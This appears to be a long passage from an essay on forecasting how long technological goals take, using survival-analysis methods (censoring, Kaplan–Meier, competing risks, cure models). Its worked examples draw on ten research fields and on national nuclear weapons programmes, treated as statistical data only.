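Counting from entry still gives no information about the years before entry. If a goal needs 30 years to become famous, the list can be used to estimate the hazard rate only after year 30. A forecaster judging a new goal needs the rate for the first 30 years, and has to make an assumption about it.

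The method also assumes that the time of entry is unrelated to the time of the event, which *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) is designed to relax. This assumption often fails for technologies. Journalists may take up a goal because a breakthrough has brought it close, in which case the hazard rate after entry will be higher than for goals in general. They may also take it up because everyone who tried has failed, in which case the rate will be lower. A compiler can check for this by noting why each goal became well known.

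### Which way a given list errs

A list of famous achievements probably has both survivorship bias and left truncation, which pull the average in opposite directions. With a true average of 100 years and 3 percent growth, a list restricted to successes that took at least 30 years would average 30 + 25 = 55 years. The table compares this with the other cases, all with a hazard rate of 1 percent.

| How the compiler made the list | Average duration on the list |
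|---|---|
| Every goal from the year people set it, followed until met | 100 years |
| Only goals already met, all set 65 years ago | 29 years |
| Only goals already met, with 3% growth | 25 years |
| Only goals already met after at least 30 years, with 3% growth | 55 years |
| Every goal that went unmet for 30 years, followed until met | 130 years |

For the errors to cancel at 3 percent growth, the list would have to leave out every goal that people met within 75 years. Few lists are that strict, so a list of successes from a fast-growing field will almost always make achievement look too quick. At 0.5 percent growth, a cut-off of 33 years would cancel the errors, and a longer one would make achievement look too slow. *BETS* (2020) found similar opposing errors in three early studies of COVID-19. Leaving out cases confirmed after January shortened their estimates of the incubation period,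 and ignoring the growth of the epidemic lengthened them.

A reader can test any list by imagining two goals and asking whether the compiler would have included them. One was set at the start of the period and is still unmet. The other was met within a year or two of being proposed. If the compiler would have missed only the unmet goal, the average is too short, and if only the quick goal, it is too long. If the compiler would have missed both, the average is probably too short, unless the list leaves out everything that took less than several decades or the number of goals has hardly grown. If the compiler would have included both, the unfinished durations still need to be handled properly.

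Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, studied 13 technologies, including the car, the mobile phone and nuclear power. They measured the time from invention until use reached 20 percent of its peak, and found a median of 32 years. They deliberately left out "failed" technologies, largely because good data existed for the successful ones. A goal that was still unmet could not have made the list, so the median describes only technologies that caught on.

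They noticed that newer products seemed to have spread faster, and said a larger sample was needed to confirm it. By their dates, the seven technologies invented before 1960 took 46 years on average and the six invented later took 26. Truncation alone could produce such a gap. The flat-screen television, which they date to 1988, had only 28 years to qualify by 2016, while the car had 131. They acknowledge that their definition adds to the effect. Where a market is still growing, they use its current size as the peak, so a new product is counted as reaching the 20 percent mark too early.

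One of the 13, LED bulbs, had not reached the mark. They made up only 0.6 percent of bulbs in British homes in 2016, but the list counts the 24 years from their invention to 2016 as a finished duration. Treating that figure as "more than 24" would put the median anywhere from 32 to 39 years. LEDs have since become common, so the true median is probably near the lower end.

A constant hazard rate fits these 13 technologies badly. They took 36 years on average, so with a constant rate five or six should have taken less than 20 years, but none did. Gross and colleagues measured the whole route from laboratory to mass use, which resembles the example with four stages more than the one with a single chance of success each year. The missing slow cases therefore distort the average less than the simple formulas suggest, though the missing failures remain a separate problem.

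It is harder to tell whether quickly achieved goals are missing. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal suspects that unusually hard conjectures are more likely to become notable, and the same may be true of technologies. A list written before anyone knew the outcomes would avoid the bias towards successes, but could still favour goals that were already old and famous.

The writer Brian Potter's list of 166 inventions has a clearer gap, because it leaves out anything that is already possible but that nobody has yet invented. Potter asked the AI model Claude when each invention on the list first became possible and when someone made it. In the extract that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, he concludes that the delay was not particularly large for most of them. Because of the gap, typical delays are longer than his figures.

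## How can a goal still unmet be counted?

Forecasters know only that an unmet goal's duration exceeds the time people have spent on it so far, and they can count the goal by using that lower bound. Statisticians have two main ways to do this. The simpler one assumes a constant hazard rate and estimates that rate. The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes no particular pattern and estimates the whole survival function.

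Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who dated the ten technologies mentioned in the first section, compiled a data set small enough to work through by hand. In about 2021 they studied ten academic fields, each aiming to develop a technology: AI, clean (lab-grown) meat, DNA nanotechnology, fusion power, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, atomically precise manufacturing and SENS. Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects with every atom in a chosen place. SENS (strategies for engineered negligible senescence) is a programme to repair the damage of ageing.

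They counted the years from when someone first deliberately explored a technology until its field became self-sustaining, which they also call establishment. A self-sustaining field can attract money and researchers without depending on a few people or funders. They judged that quantum computing was not yet self-sustaining in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with money meant for basic science. They judged that it was by 1996, because a 1994 algorithm by Peter Shor had made the technology strategically important and the US government was inviting research proposals.

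A field is established long before its technology is completed. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment date the establishment of fusion research to 1955, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. They date the establishment of AI to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is where the count for AGI begins. Their data can show how the methods work on real histories, but they don't provide a base rate for completing a technology.

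Eight fields became established, after 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (clean meat). Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS were still not established when Snodin wrote, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

### The likelihood of an unfinished duration

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a particular assumption, such as a hazard rate of 3 percent. The usual estimate is the rate that makes the data most probable. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, shows how finished and unfinished durations enter the same calculation. A goal met after *t* years contributes the survival function at *t*, which is the probability of staying unmet for at least *t* years, multiplied by the hazard rate. A goal still unmet after *t* years contributes only the survival function at *t*, because we know only that it has lasted at least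 that long.

With a constant hazard rate *h*, the survival function is e^(−*ht*). The field that took 19 years therefore contributes *h* × e^(−19*h*), and the one whose goal is still unmet after 31 years contributes e^(−31*h*). The table gives these values for three assumed rates. The last column shows the product of all ten fields' contributions, compared with the highest value that any rate can give.

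| Assumed hazard rate | Established in about year 19 | Still waiting after 31 years | All ten fields, relative to the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 73% | 3% |
| 3% | 1.7% | 39% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.02% |

The field that took 19 years fits a rate of 10 percent almost as well as a rate of 3 percent. The field still not established after 31 years is strong evidence against 10 percent, because at that rate about 95 percent of fields would have become established by then. Dropping the unfinished fields therefore discards some of the best evidence against high rates. A rate of 1 percent fits the two unfinished fields but makes eight successes in so short a time very unlikely.

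### Successes divided by years of trying

The best rate has a simple formula. Let *D* be the number of successes and *Y* the total years of trying, finished and unfinished together. Each success contributes a factor of *h* and each year of trying a factor of e^(−*h*), so the likelihood of the whole set is

*L* = *h*^*D* × e^(−*hY*)

Its logarithm, *D* ln *h* − *hY*, peaks at the same rate and is easier to work with. As *h* rises, the first term grows at the rate *D*/*h* and the second takes away *Y*. At the peak these balance, so *D*/*h* = *Y*, which gives

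*h* = *D*/*Y*

This is the rough estimate from the first section. For the ten fields, the eight finished durations add up to 188 years and the two unfinished ones to 71, for a total of 259. The hazard rate is 8/259, about 3.1 percent a year, and the average duration is its reciprocal, 259/8 = 32.4 years.

Rocke (2024) warns in *Basic Quantities and Models* against the two shortcuts that failed for the imaginary goals in the first section. Here, averaging only the finished durations gives 23.5 years, and treating all ten as finished gives 25.9. The likelihood method also adds the 71 years from the two unfinished fields to the total, but it divides by the eight successes, not the ten fields. Those 71 years therefore raise the 23.5-year average by 71/8, or 8.9 years.

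Rodríguez points out that *D*/*Y* is the best estimate only if the hazard rate stays constant. A simple check is to split the years of trying into periods and work out a rate for each.

| Years since the field's origin | Years of trying | Fields established | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 75 | 6 | 8.0% |
| Over 30 | 44 | 1 | 2.3% |

Ten fields are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and the boundaries are a matter of choice. But a constant rate of 3.1 percent implies that between three and four of the ten should have become established within 15 years, and only genetic circuits did. Snodin's account of the histories suggests a reason. In the 20 years before a field became established, it usually acquired funders who accepted a high risk of failure, early prototypes and a network of researchers, which took most fields years to gather. A forecaster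 who applied 3.1 percent to every field would overestimate the chances of a new field and underestimate those of one in its sixteenth year.

Statisticians can replace the constant rate with a more flexible formula. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) lists several, including the Weibull model, whose hazard rate can rise or fall steadily, and the log-logistic model, whose rate can rise and then fall. The log-logistic pattern looks closer to these ten fields. But each formula makes an assumption about what happens after the last observation, and with so few cases it would be hard to tell whether that assumption is right.

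### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, both students of the statistician John Tukey at Princeton, developed their method separately. Meier started in 1952 from a paper on how long cancer patients live. Kaplan started a year later at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he wanted to know how long vacuum tubes would last in undersea telephone cables. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018, the second author being a namesake) describes how both men sent manuscripts to the same journal. Its editor wanted one joint paper, and they spent four years reconciling their approaches by letter. Other researchers cited the paper only about once a year in its first decade, but it is now the most cited paper in statistics.

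*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduces the method with made-up figures for a test of manufactured items. In a first batch of 100 items, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second, which leaves 15. A second batch of 1,000 starts a year later. When the test ends, after one year for this batch, 750 of its items have failed and 250 are still working. The aim is to estimate the share of items that last two years.

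If the analyst drops the 250 unfinished items, 15 of the remaining 850 lasted two years, or 1.8 percent. Kaplan and Meier call that absurd, since 15 percent of the first batch lasted that long. They instead estimate survival one year at a time. Of all 1,100 items, 280 survived their first year, or 25.5 percent. Only the 30 survivors of the first batch entered a second year, and half of them survived it. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 12.7 percent lasting two years. The second batch provides no data on the second year, but it makes the estimate for the first year much more reliable.

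The general method takes a new step each time an event occurs. Let *r* be the number of goals at risk just before a success, meaning goals that nobody has met and that are still under observation, and let *d* be the number met at that moment. The share of goals still unmet after *t* years is the product of one factor for each moment of success up to *t*:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*r*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*r*₂) × …

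A goal still unmet when its observation ends adds no factor of its own to the calculation, but it counts in *r* until then. The calculation for the ten fields has six steps.

| Year | Fields at risk | Established in that year | Factor | Share not yet established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 30% |
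| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

Up to year 26, the result is the same as simple counting because no field had been censored by then. The two unfinished fields are censored at 31 and 40 years, which reduces the number at risk from three to one without lowering the curve. When the last field becomes established at 63 years, the curve drops from 30 percent to zero.

The choice of method matters when a data set contains many recent cases, as most do. Stalpers and Kaplan reanalysed the 50 breast cancer patients whom the surgeon William Halsted reported on in 1894. Nineteen had died, so a simple count gives 62 percent survival. But Halsted had operated on them over the previous five years, some of them only weeks before his report. The Kaplan–Meier curve puts survival beyond three years at 41 percent. Short follow-up made Halsted's results look better than they were, but in a list with many recent goals,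 it would make technology look slower than it is if every unmet goal were counted as a failure.

### Why the median hardly moves

The eight successes took a median of 18 years. The Kaplan–Meier curve for all ten fields first reaches 50 percent at 19 years, which by convention is the median, or half-life. The mean rises much more, from 23.5 years for the successes to 32.4 for all ten fields if the hazard rate is assumed constant.

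The median depends only on the order of the durations. Both unfinished fields had already passed 26 years, so they belong in the slower half whether they eventually take 50 years or 500. Including them moves the middle of the list along by one place, which is a small change because most of the durations there are close together. The convention does make the median look slightly shorter, however, because the curve stays at 50 percent from year 19 to year 26, and the midpoint of that stretch is 22.5 years.

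An average has to account for how long the slow fields last. Kaplan and Meier calculate it as the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve. Here the curve is at 100 percent for five years, 90 for eleven, 70 for one, 60 for two, 50 for seven and 30 for 37, which gives an average of 31.4 years. Snodin reports the same figure, rounded to 31.

Just over a third of that area comes from the long flat stretch after year 26, and clean meat alone determines where that stretch ends. The reference article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent procedure, devised by the statistician Bradley Efron, that makes this dependence easier to see. Each of the ten fields starts with a weight of 10 percent. The weight of the field that was unfinished at 31 years is split equally between the two longer durations, 40 and 63, so that each has 15 percent. The 15 percent at 40, which is also unfinished, then moves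 to 63, the only longer duration. Clean meat now has 30 percent of the weight and accounts for 0.3 × 63 = 18.9 of the 31.4 years. In effect, both unfinished fields are treated as if they will become established in year 63 because clean meat did.

Snodin warns against taking the curve at face value because a field could take longer than 65 years. The figure of 63 years for clean meat is also open to question. It counts from about 1950 because the Dutch researcher Willem van Eelen began working on clean meat in that decade, but Snodin also mentions work by NASA in the 1970s. If the count started in 1975, a date assumed for illustration, clean meat would have taken 38 years, and the longest duration in the data would be the unfinished one of 40 years. The curve would then fall to 15 percent and stop, without showing when, or whether, it reaches zero. The average would be undefined, but the median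 would still be 19 years.

Kaplan and Meier recommend a limited average in such cases. The analyst picks a cut-off and calculates the average number of years a case spends waiting before it. With a 40-year cut-off, the limited average for the ten fields is 24.5 years with the original date for clean meat and 24.2 with the later one. It is much steadier than the full average, but it does not measure durations beyond 40 years, which may be the ones a forecaster cares about most.

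Further waiting also affects the two estimates differently. If both unfinished fields were still not established five years after Snodin's study, the constant-hazard average would rise from 32.4 to 33.6 years. The Kaplan–Meier curve would not change, because no field in the data became established between year 31 and year 63. The constant-hazard method uses every year of waiting because it assumes that a field has the same chance of becoming established each year.

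### How uncertain ten cases leave the answer

Rocke shows that the relative precision of an estimated constant hazard rate depends only on the number of successes. Unfinished cases change the estimate but do not reduce its percentage error. The typical relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes, so it is 35 percent with eight successes and 10 percent with about 100.

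Rocke recommends a range based on the likelihood itself, which tends to work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when cases are few. The range includes every hazard rate that makes the data at least about 15 percent as probable as the best-fitting rate does, which gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval. For the ten fields, it runs from 1.4 to 5.7 percent a year, which corresponds to an average duration of 17 to 71 years. The naive average of 23.5 years is well inside that range, so ten fields are too few to show from the numbers alone that it is wrong. The correction is still justified because the error has a known cause and, with unfinished fields this old, a known direction.

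The Kaplan–Meier curve is just as uncertain. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives a formula suited to small samples, which puts the 95 percent interval for the share of fields not yet established after 19 years at 18 to 75 percent. The interval is narrower in the article's example, a study of 138 men with liver cirrhosis, 88 of whom died, where estimated five-year survival is 43 percent, with an interval of 34 to 52. After 26 years, the share of fields not yet established is 30 percent, with an interval of 7 to 58. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the true median could easily be later than 26 years. It is unlikely to be earlier than 16. If it were, each field would have had a better than even chance of becoming established by then, and the chance of seeing at most one in ten do so would be about 1 percent.

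Adding one case could also move the median a long way. Suppose the data included a hypothetical eleventh field that was ten years old and not yet established. It would be at risk only for the first step, where the factor would become 10/11 instead of 9/10. The curve would then stand at 50.5 percent after year 19 instead of 50 percent, and the median would rise from 19 years to 26, because the curve is flat near the halfway mark between those years.

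### How the fields got onto the list

Methods for handling unfinished durations cannot correct for fields that the compilers never considered. Snodin advises readers to treat the results as facts about these ten fields before asking how far they apply to others. He and Kinniment favoured fields that were fairly recent and had a clear technological goal. They also favoured large fields, partly because information on them was easier to find. According to *Overview*, they collected data on reusable spaceflight too, but left it out because most of the work took place outside universities.

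Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then never become self-sustaining. Snodin thinks the two on their list, atomically precise manufacturing and SENS, probably reflect the circles he and Kinniment moved in, where people are interested in effective altruism and futurism. Those circles may favour very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. In 2020 neither field had an early prototype, and both faced criticism from mainstream scientists. The other eight fields all had a prototype, and no such opposition, by the year they became established.

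Failures missing from the list matter more than the two unfinished durations already on it. If Snodin and Kinniment had overlooked four more fields, each still not established after 30 years, adding them would move the Kaplan–Meier median from 19 to 26 years. With five such fields, the curve would still be at 53 percent after year 26 and would not fall again until clean meat became established, so the median would rise to 63 years. The constant-hazard average would rise to 409/8, about 51 years. The median is steady when unfinished fields last longer than expected, but it can be too low when the compiler has left them out.

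Snodin also warns of a possible bias in the opposite direction. Fields that aim at a "big" technology may take longer than most to become self-sustaining, in which case the ten durations would overstate how long an ordinary field takes. Nobody has measured how much either kind of selection matters here.

The dates are also judgements. For each field, the same person chose the establishment year and recorded the 29 factors, such as funding and prototypes, that might explain it. Snodin suspects this may have drawn them towards years when several factors changed at once. For fusion they chose 1955, roughly halfway between the false report of 1951 and the release of secret research in 1958. Moving that date by three years would change the constant-hazard average by less than half a year, so the choice of fields is a much bigger worry than the choice of dates.

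### What the end of observation must not reveal

Both methods rest on the assumption that stopping observation gives no information about a goal's prospects. According to Rodríguez, all an analyst may learn from an unfinished duration of *t* years is that the true duration is longer than *t*. A goal that drops out of the data after 31 years must have the same chances from then on as other goals still unmet after 31 years.

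Snodin and Kinniment's data meet this condition in one respect. The records of the two unfinished fields end because the study ended, and it would have ended then however the fields were doing. But the Kaplan–Meier curve also uses clean meat to represent what happens to fields over 40 years old. In clean meat, a few determined people adapted existing methods for growing tissue. Atomically precise manufacturing may have no such methods to adapt, and the formula can't account for that difference.

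The assumption can also fail when conditions change over time. Kaplan and Meier give the example of surgeons who adopt a new technique five years before someone analyses the data. Only recent patients benefit, and they have the shortest records. The curve would then combine early survival under both techniques with late survival under the old one. The same could happen with technologies if newer fields become established faster because funders have more money or researchers have better tools. To check for this, Kaplan and Meier suggest grouping the cases by starting date and comparing the curves, but groups of five fields each would be too small to reveal much.

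Kaplan and Meier point out that nobody can test the assumption from the durations alone. Any set of finished and unfinished durations fits a model in which the end of observation is unrelated to the outcome, as well as many models in which the two are related. A compiler therefore has to record why each observation ended. It is harmless if the study closed in 2021, but if the funders gave up after a string of bad results, both methods would be too optimistic.

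## What if a goal is abandoned or impossible?

Abandoned goals usually have worse prospects than the goals that remain in the data, because people tend to give up on goals that look hopeless. Impossible goals cause a different error, because no amount of further work could achieve them.

### Two ways for a record to end

In studies of hip replacements, the event is usually a second operation to replace a failed implant. Death is a competing risk because a patient who dies with a working implant will never need that operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that analysts who treat dead patients as if they had merely left the study therefore overestimate the share of implants that will need replacing.

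The usual remedy is to give each ending its own hazard rate. Let *s* be the chance per year that a running project succeeds and *a* the chance per year that its backers abandon it. If both rates are constant, the probability that the project has succeeded within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = *s*/(*s* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *a*)*t*))

The first factor is the share of endings that are successes, and the second is the share of projects that have ended either way by year *t*. Statisticians call *F*(*t*) the cumulative incidence of success. It levels off at *s*/(*s* + *a*) as *t* grows.

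### Nuclear weapons programmes

National programmes to build a nuclear bomb suit this calculation well because many governments tried the same thing and historians have documented many of the failures. Sempere's 2020 survey lists 34 countries that tried, of which 9 succeeded. He considers the history uncertain for 6 of the other 25: Algeria, Canada, Iran, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and Spain. The successes took 14 years on average, and the other 19 failures lasted 20 years on average.

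The nine successes therefore account for 9 × 14 = 126 programme-years and the 19 failures for 19 × 20 = 380, a total of 506. Dividing each count by 506 gives a success rate of 1.8 percent a year and an abandonment rate of 3.8 percent a year. A forecaster who looked only at the successes would estimate a success rate of 1/14, or about 7 percent a year, which is four times the rate calculated from all the programmes.

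The counts and averages in this calculation come from Sempere, but the constant rates are an assumption. The table shows each method's estimate of a new programme's chance of success.

| Years since the start | Successes only (7.1% a year) | Abandonment treated as neutral (1.8% a year) | Abandonment treated as a competing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 16% | 14% |
| 20 | 76% | 30% | 22% |
| 50 | 97% | 59% | 30% |
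| 100 | More than 99% | 83% | 32% |

The two right-hand columns use the same data and success rate. They differ little at ten years, when few governments have given up. After that, the middle column keeps climbing towards 100 percent, as if every programme would eventually succeed, although 19 of the 28 had already ended in failure. The last column levels off at 9/28, or 32 percent.

The rate of 1.8 percent is sound. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* proves that a competing event does not invalidate the estimate when the aim is only to estimate a hazard rate. Among programmes still running, about 1.8 percent succeeded each year, whatever later happened to the others. The mistake comes when the analyst turns that rate into a probability of success without accounting for programmes that end without succeeding.

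The middle column estimates how programmes would have fared if no government had ever given up. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes such figures as probabilities for an ideal world in which the other endings do not exist. A forecaster may well want such a figure, for example when judging a technology that rich companies seem determined to build. But it depends on how the 19 abandoned programmes would have done, which nobody observed. The final share would be 32 percent if none of them would ever have succeeded, and 100 percent if all of them would have. The middle column assumes that they had the same prospects each year as the programmes that carried on.

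### Why the successes look so quick

If programmes succeed and are abandoned at constant rates, successes and failures should last equally long on average, 506/28 or about 18 years. The average duration of the successes therefore reflects how fast programmes end for any reason, and a higher rate of abandonment shortens it. If governments had abandoned programmes at twice the rate, fewer would have succeeded, but the successes would have been quicker on average, because more of the slow programmes would have been abandoned first.

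The real averages were 14 and 20 years, so the rates were probably not quite constant. Successes may have tended to come early, while older programmes became more likely to close. But Sempere gives standard deviations of 13 years for the successes and 11 for the failures, and with so few cases a gap of six years could easily be due to chance.

Leaving out the six uncertain countries matters more. Dropping a case like Iran's because its outcome is unknown is the same mistake as ignoring a censored duration. If we assume for illustration that all six tried for 20 years without success, the total is 626 years and the success rate is 1.4 percent.

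### What counts as a programme

Other researchers get much higher success rates by counting fewer countries. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. That means 32 percent of the countries that explored a programme succeeded, as did 59 percent of those that launched one.

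Sempere's list includes countries that hardly tried to build the bomb. Switzerland set up a secret commission in 1957 to study whether to acquire it, and the commission reported in favour, but years of further committees produced no weapon. Whether this was a failed programme or no programme at all depends on the rule for including countries in the list. Sempere counts nine successes, which is also the number of countries that have the bomb today, so he may have counted South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them, as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the share of successes from 32 to 36 percent.

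The political scientist Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 countries whose leaders decided to pursue the bomb. He counts the years from that decision to the first successful test, or to deployment if there was no test. Ten countries succeeded, six gave up, and Iran was unresolved after 26 years. The table uses his durations.

| Programmes begun | Successes | Abandoned | Years of trying | Success rate | Abandonment rate |
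|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 0 | 53 | 13% a year | 0 |
| 1970 or later | 3 | 6 | 159 | 1.9% a year | 3.8% a year |
| All | 10 | 6 | 212 | 4.7% a year | 2.8% a year |

If the six abandoned programmes are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of success within 30 years is 83 percent. The competing-risks estimate is 62 percent, slightly above the share that had actually succeeded (10 of 17) because it allows for Iran.

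The difference between the first two rows is harder to deal with. A forecaster looking at the record in 1975 would have found seven successes in seven attempts, with an average time of between seven and eight years. Of the ten countries that started from 1970 onwards, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years. Methods for unfinished durations would not have helped the forecaster, because none of the early programmes was unfinished or abandoned.

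The slowdown surprised specialists too. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry could easily make a bomb. Hymans thinks such forecasts left out management. In his view, scientists work well when leaders respect their professional standards, and leaders in countries with weak institutions often interfere. It also seems likely that the countries with the strongest science went first. Either way, the early cases were not representative of the later ones, so the average over all 17 is not a good estimate for either group.

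Success is hard to date, even for a bomb. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) reports that Pakistan started its program in 1972, produced weapons-grade uranium and tested a device without it in 1983, could drop a bomb from a plane by 1986, and held its first full tests in 1998. Depending on which milestone counts as success, the program took 11 to 26 years. Hymans uses 18. Using 26 instead would lower his overall success rate only from 4.7 to 4.5 percent, so the choice of date matters far less than the entry rule and the starting period.

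### Who gives up?

Political scientists have applied duration models to proliferation for over twenty years, mainly to learn which countries seek the bomb. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to a weapon into three stages. Countries were more likely to advance if they were economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great power's protection and traded little with the rest of the world. Koch modelled the decisions to start and to speed up a programme. She found that governments were less likely to speed up their programmes if civilian control was weak, and more likely to if they had independent nuclear agencies.

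These findings describe what raises or lowers the hazard rate, which a forecaster needs to know to choose comparable cases. They are also evidence against assuming that every programme has the same rate. A single rate would average Switzerland's committees with the Manhattan Project, though the two countries had little in common except the goal.

In *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, Mattiacci and Jones (2016) treat abandonment as an outcome in its own right. Their multistate model has a separate hazard rate for each move a country can make, from no programme to pursuit, from pursuit to acquisition, and back again. Countries with more nuclear know-how were more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, but also more likely to give it up. They argue that such a country loses less by stopping because it could restart easily.

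The countries that gave up were not always the ones least likely to succeed. If many capable countries stopped by choice, the method that treats abandonment as unrelated to a programme's prospects could understate how often programmes would succeed if every country persisted. Other programmes ended by force. Israel destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in an air strike in 2007, which gives little information about how long Syria's engineers would have needed. To separate these cases, forecasters need to know why each programme stopped as well as how long it lasted.

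Abandonment may also be temporary. Iraq rebuilt its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981, and Hymans dates the Iraqi effort only from 1982. Similar restarts are common in technology. Flying cars, for example, have been revived under other names. A two-ending model would record each restart as a failure followed by an unrelated new attempt.

*Is there a "theory" for nuclear proliferation?* takes a much simpler approach than these models. It fits a curve to the dates at which nine countries first had the bomb, and finds that their number has grown roughly with the square root of the years since 1945. The fit is excellent, but the curve uses no information about countries that tried and failed, so it can't be used to estimate a new programme's chance of success.

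### The cure model

Bombs are at least possible, and everyone has known that since 1945. For a list that may contain impossible goals, the cure model adds one number to the constant-hazard model, the cure fraction *c*. If *h* is the hazard rate of the possible goals, the share of all goals still unmet after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)e^(−*ht*)

The possible goals run down towards zero, and the impossible ones stay on the list for ever. The curve therefore flattens out at *c*.

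The idea comes from cancer research. In 1949, J. W. Boag noticed that the survival times of patients who died of cancer followed a regular pattern, but that many patients treated early were still alive and symptom-free years later. He concluded that treatment had permanently cured a share of patients, and he estimated that share from the records of 121 women with breast cancer. Maller, Resnick and colleagues reanalyzed his data in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (2024) and found that the Kaplan–Meier curve levels off at about 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 48 percent.

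Boag gave the uncured patients a lognormal distribution of survival times, in which the hazard rate first rises and then falls. The version above, with a constant rate for the uncured, follows Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage's 1952 work. By 1982 Vernon Farewell had allowed both the chance of being cured and the survival of the uncured to vary with a patient's characteristics (Amico and Van Keilegom, *Cure models in survival analysis*, 2017). Economists use the same model for unemployed people who never find another job, and engineers use it for machines that never fail.

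For technology, the most useful result is the chance that a goal is impossible, given how long people have already tried. Suppose that 20 out of 100 goals are impossible and the other 80 have a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. After 65 years, people have met 38 of the 80. Of the 62 goals still unmet, 20 are impossible, so the chance that any one of them is impossible has risen from 20 to 32 percent. In symbols, the chance is *c*/*S*(*t*), where *c* is the share of all goals that are impossible and *S*(*t*) is the share still unmet after *t* years. Maller and colleagues give the same formula for the probability that a surviving patient is cured.

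The size of the increase depends heavily on how fast people meet possible goals.

| Hazard rate of possible goals | Chance of impossibility at the start | After 65 years without success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 20% | 23% |
| 1% a year | 20% | 32% |
| 3% a year | 20% | 64% |
| 10% a year | 20% | 99% |

Sixty-five years of failure is weak evidence that a goal is impossible if possible goals typically take centuries, but almost conclusive if they typically take a decade. Survivorship bias therefore also leads forecasters to conclude too quickly that an old unmet goal is impossible, because a list of famous successes gives them too high a hazard rate.

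The chance that a goal is impossible lowers the forecast for the years ahead. With a 1 percent chance of success each year, a goal known to be possible has an 18 percent chance of being achieved over the next 20 years. After 65 years of failure, the goal in the example has a 12 percent chance. Davidson similarly gives some weight to the possibility that nobody can build AGI.

### Impossible or very slow?

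The example assumed that *c* was known, but *c* is hard to estimate from data. Suppose the 20 impossible goals were actually possible but had a hazard rate of only 0.1 percent a year, and so would take 1,000 years on average. After 65 years, 60.5 percent of all the goals would be unmet, instead of 61.8 percent. Even an analyst who knew everything else about the goals would need to follow about 6,000 of them for 65 years to detect this difference with any confidence.

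Medical researchers can often get better evidence that some patients will never have the event being studied. Amico and Van Keilegom discuss 286 breast cancer patients, of whom 179 had no recorded spread to distant parts of the body. Doctors followed 88 percent of those 179 for longer than the longest recorded time to spread. The survival curve stayed flat, at about 60 percent, for more than seven years. Strong medical evidence that such patients can be cured also gave the researchers a reason to believe there was a cured group before they looked at the curve.

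Maller and colleagues state that, in general, observations have to run longer than the slowest case that could still have the event. Otherwise, cured patients are hard to distinguish from patients who will relapse later, and the calculation overestimates the chance of a cure. A single late event can also change the estimate. In Boag's data, the only death after about 90 months came at nearly 121.

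The condition is almost impossible to check because nobody can say how long the slowest possible technology should take. Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields show how a flat stretch of the curve can mislead. If clean meat had not yet become self-sustaining when they did their study, the curve would have stayed flat at 30 percent from year 26 onwards, and a careless reader might have concluded that 30 percent of fields never become self-sustaining. That 30 percent would have been three fields, including clean meat, which became self-sustaining after 63 years.

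Statisticians disagree about whether to use a cure model in such cases. Maller and colleagues think allowing for cured cases does little or no harm when none exist, apart from some bias in small samples. *No cure for cure models* argues that a limited period of observation cannot support a claim as strong as "never", and recommends a competing-risks model in which some cases merely have a low rate. This objection is stronger for technology than for medicine, because the samples are tiny and there is seldom independent evidence of a cured group.

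For a forecast of a few decades, though, the choice makes little difference. In the example, the chance of success over the next 20 years is 12 percent if the hard goals are impossible and 13 percent if they take 1,000 years on average. The two models' forecasts differ much only over centuries. A forecaster can therefore use *c* for the share of goals that are impossible or so hard that they might as well be, without claiming to know which.

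### The trouble with "feasible"

Instead of estimating how many goals are impossible, a compiler could restrict the list to feasible ones. This would reasonably exclude perpetual motion machines from a reference class for fusion, but it would also favor successes. The best evidence that a goal was feasible is that somebody achieved it, so every success qualifies automatically. The compiler has to judge whether each unmet goal is feasible, and is least likely to include those that have gone badly.

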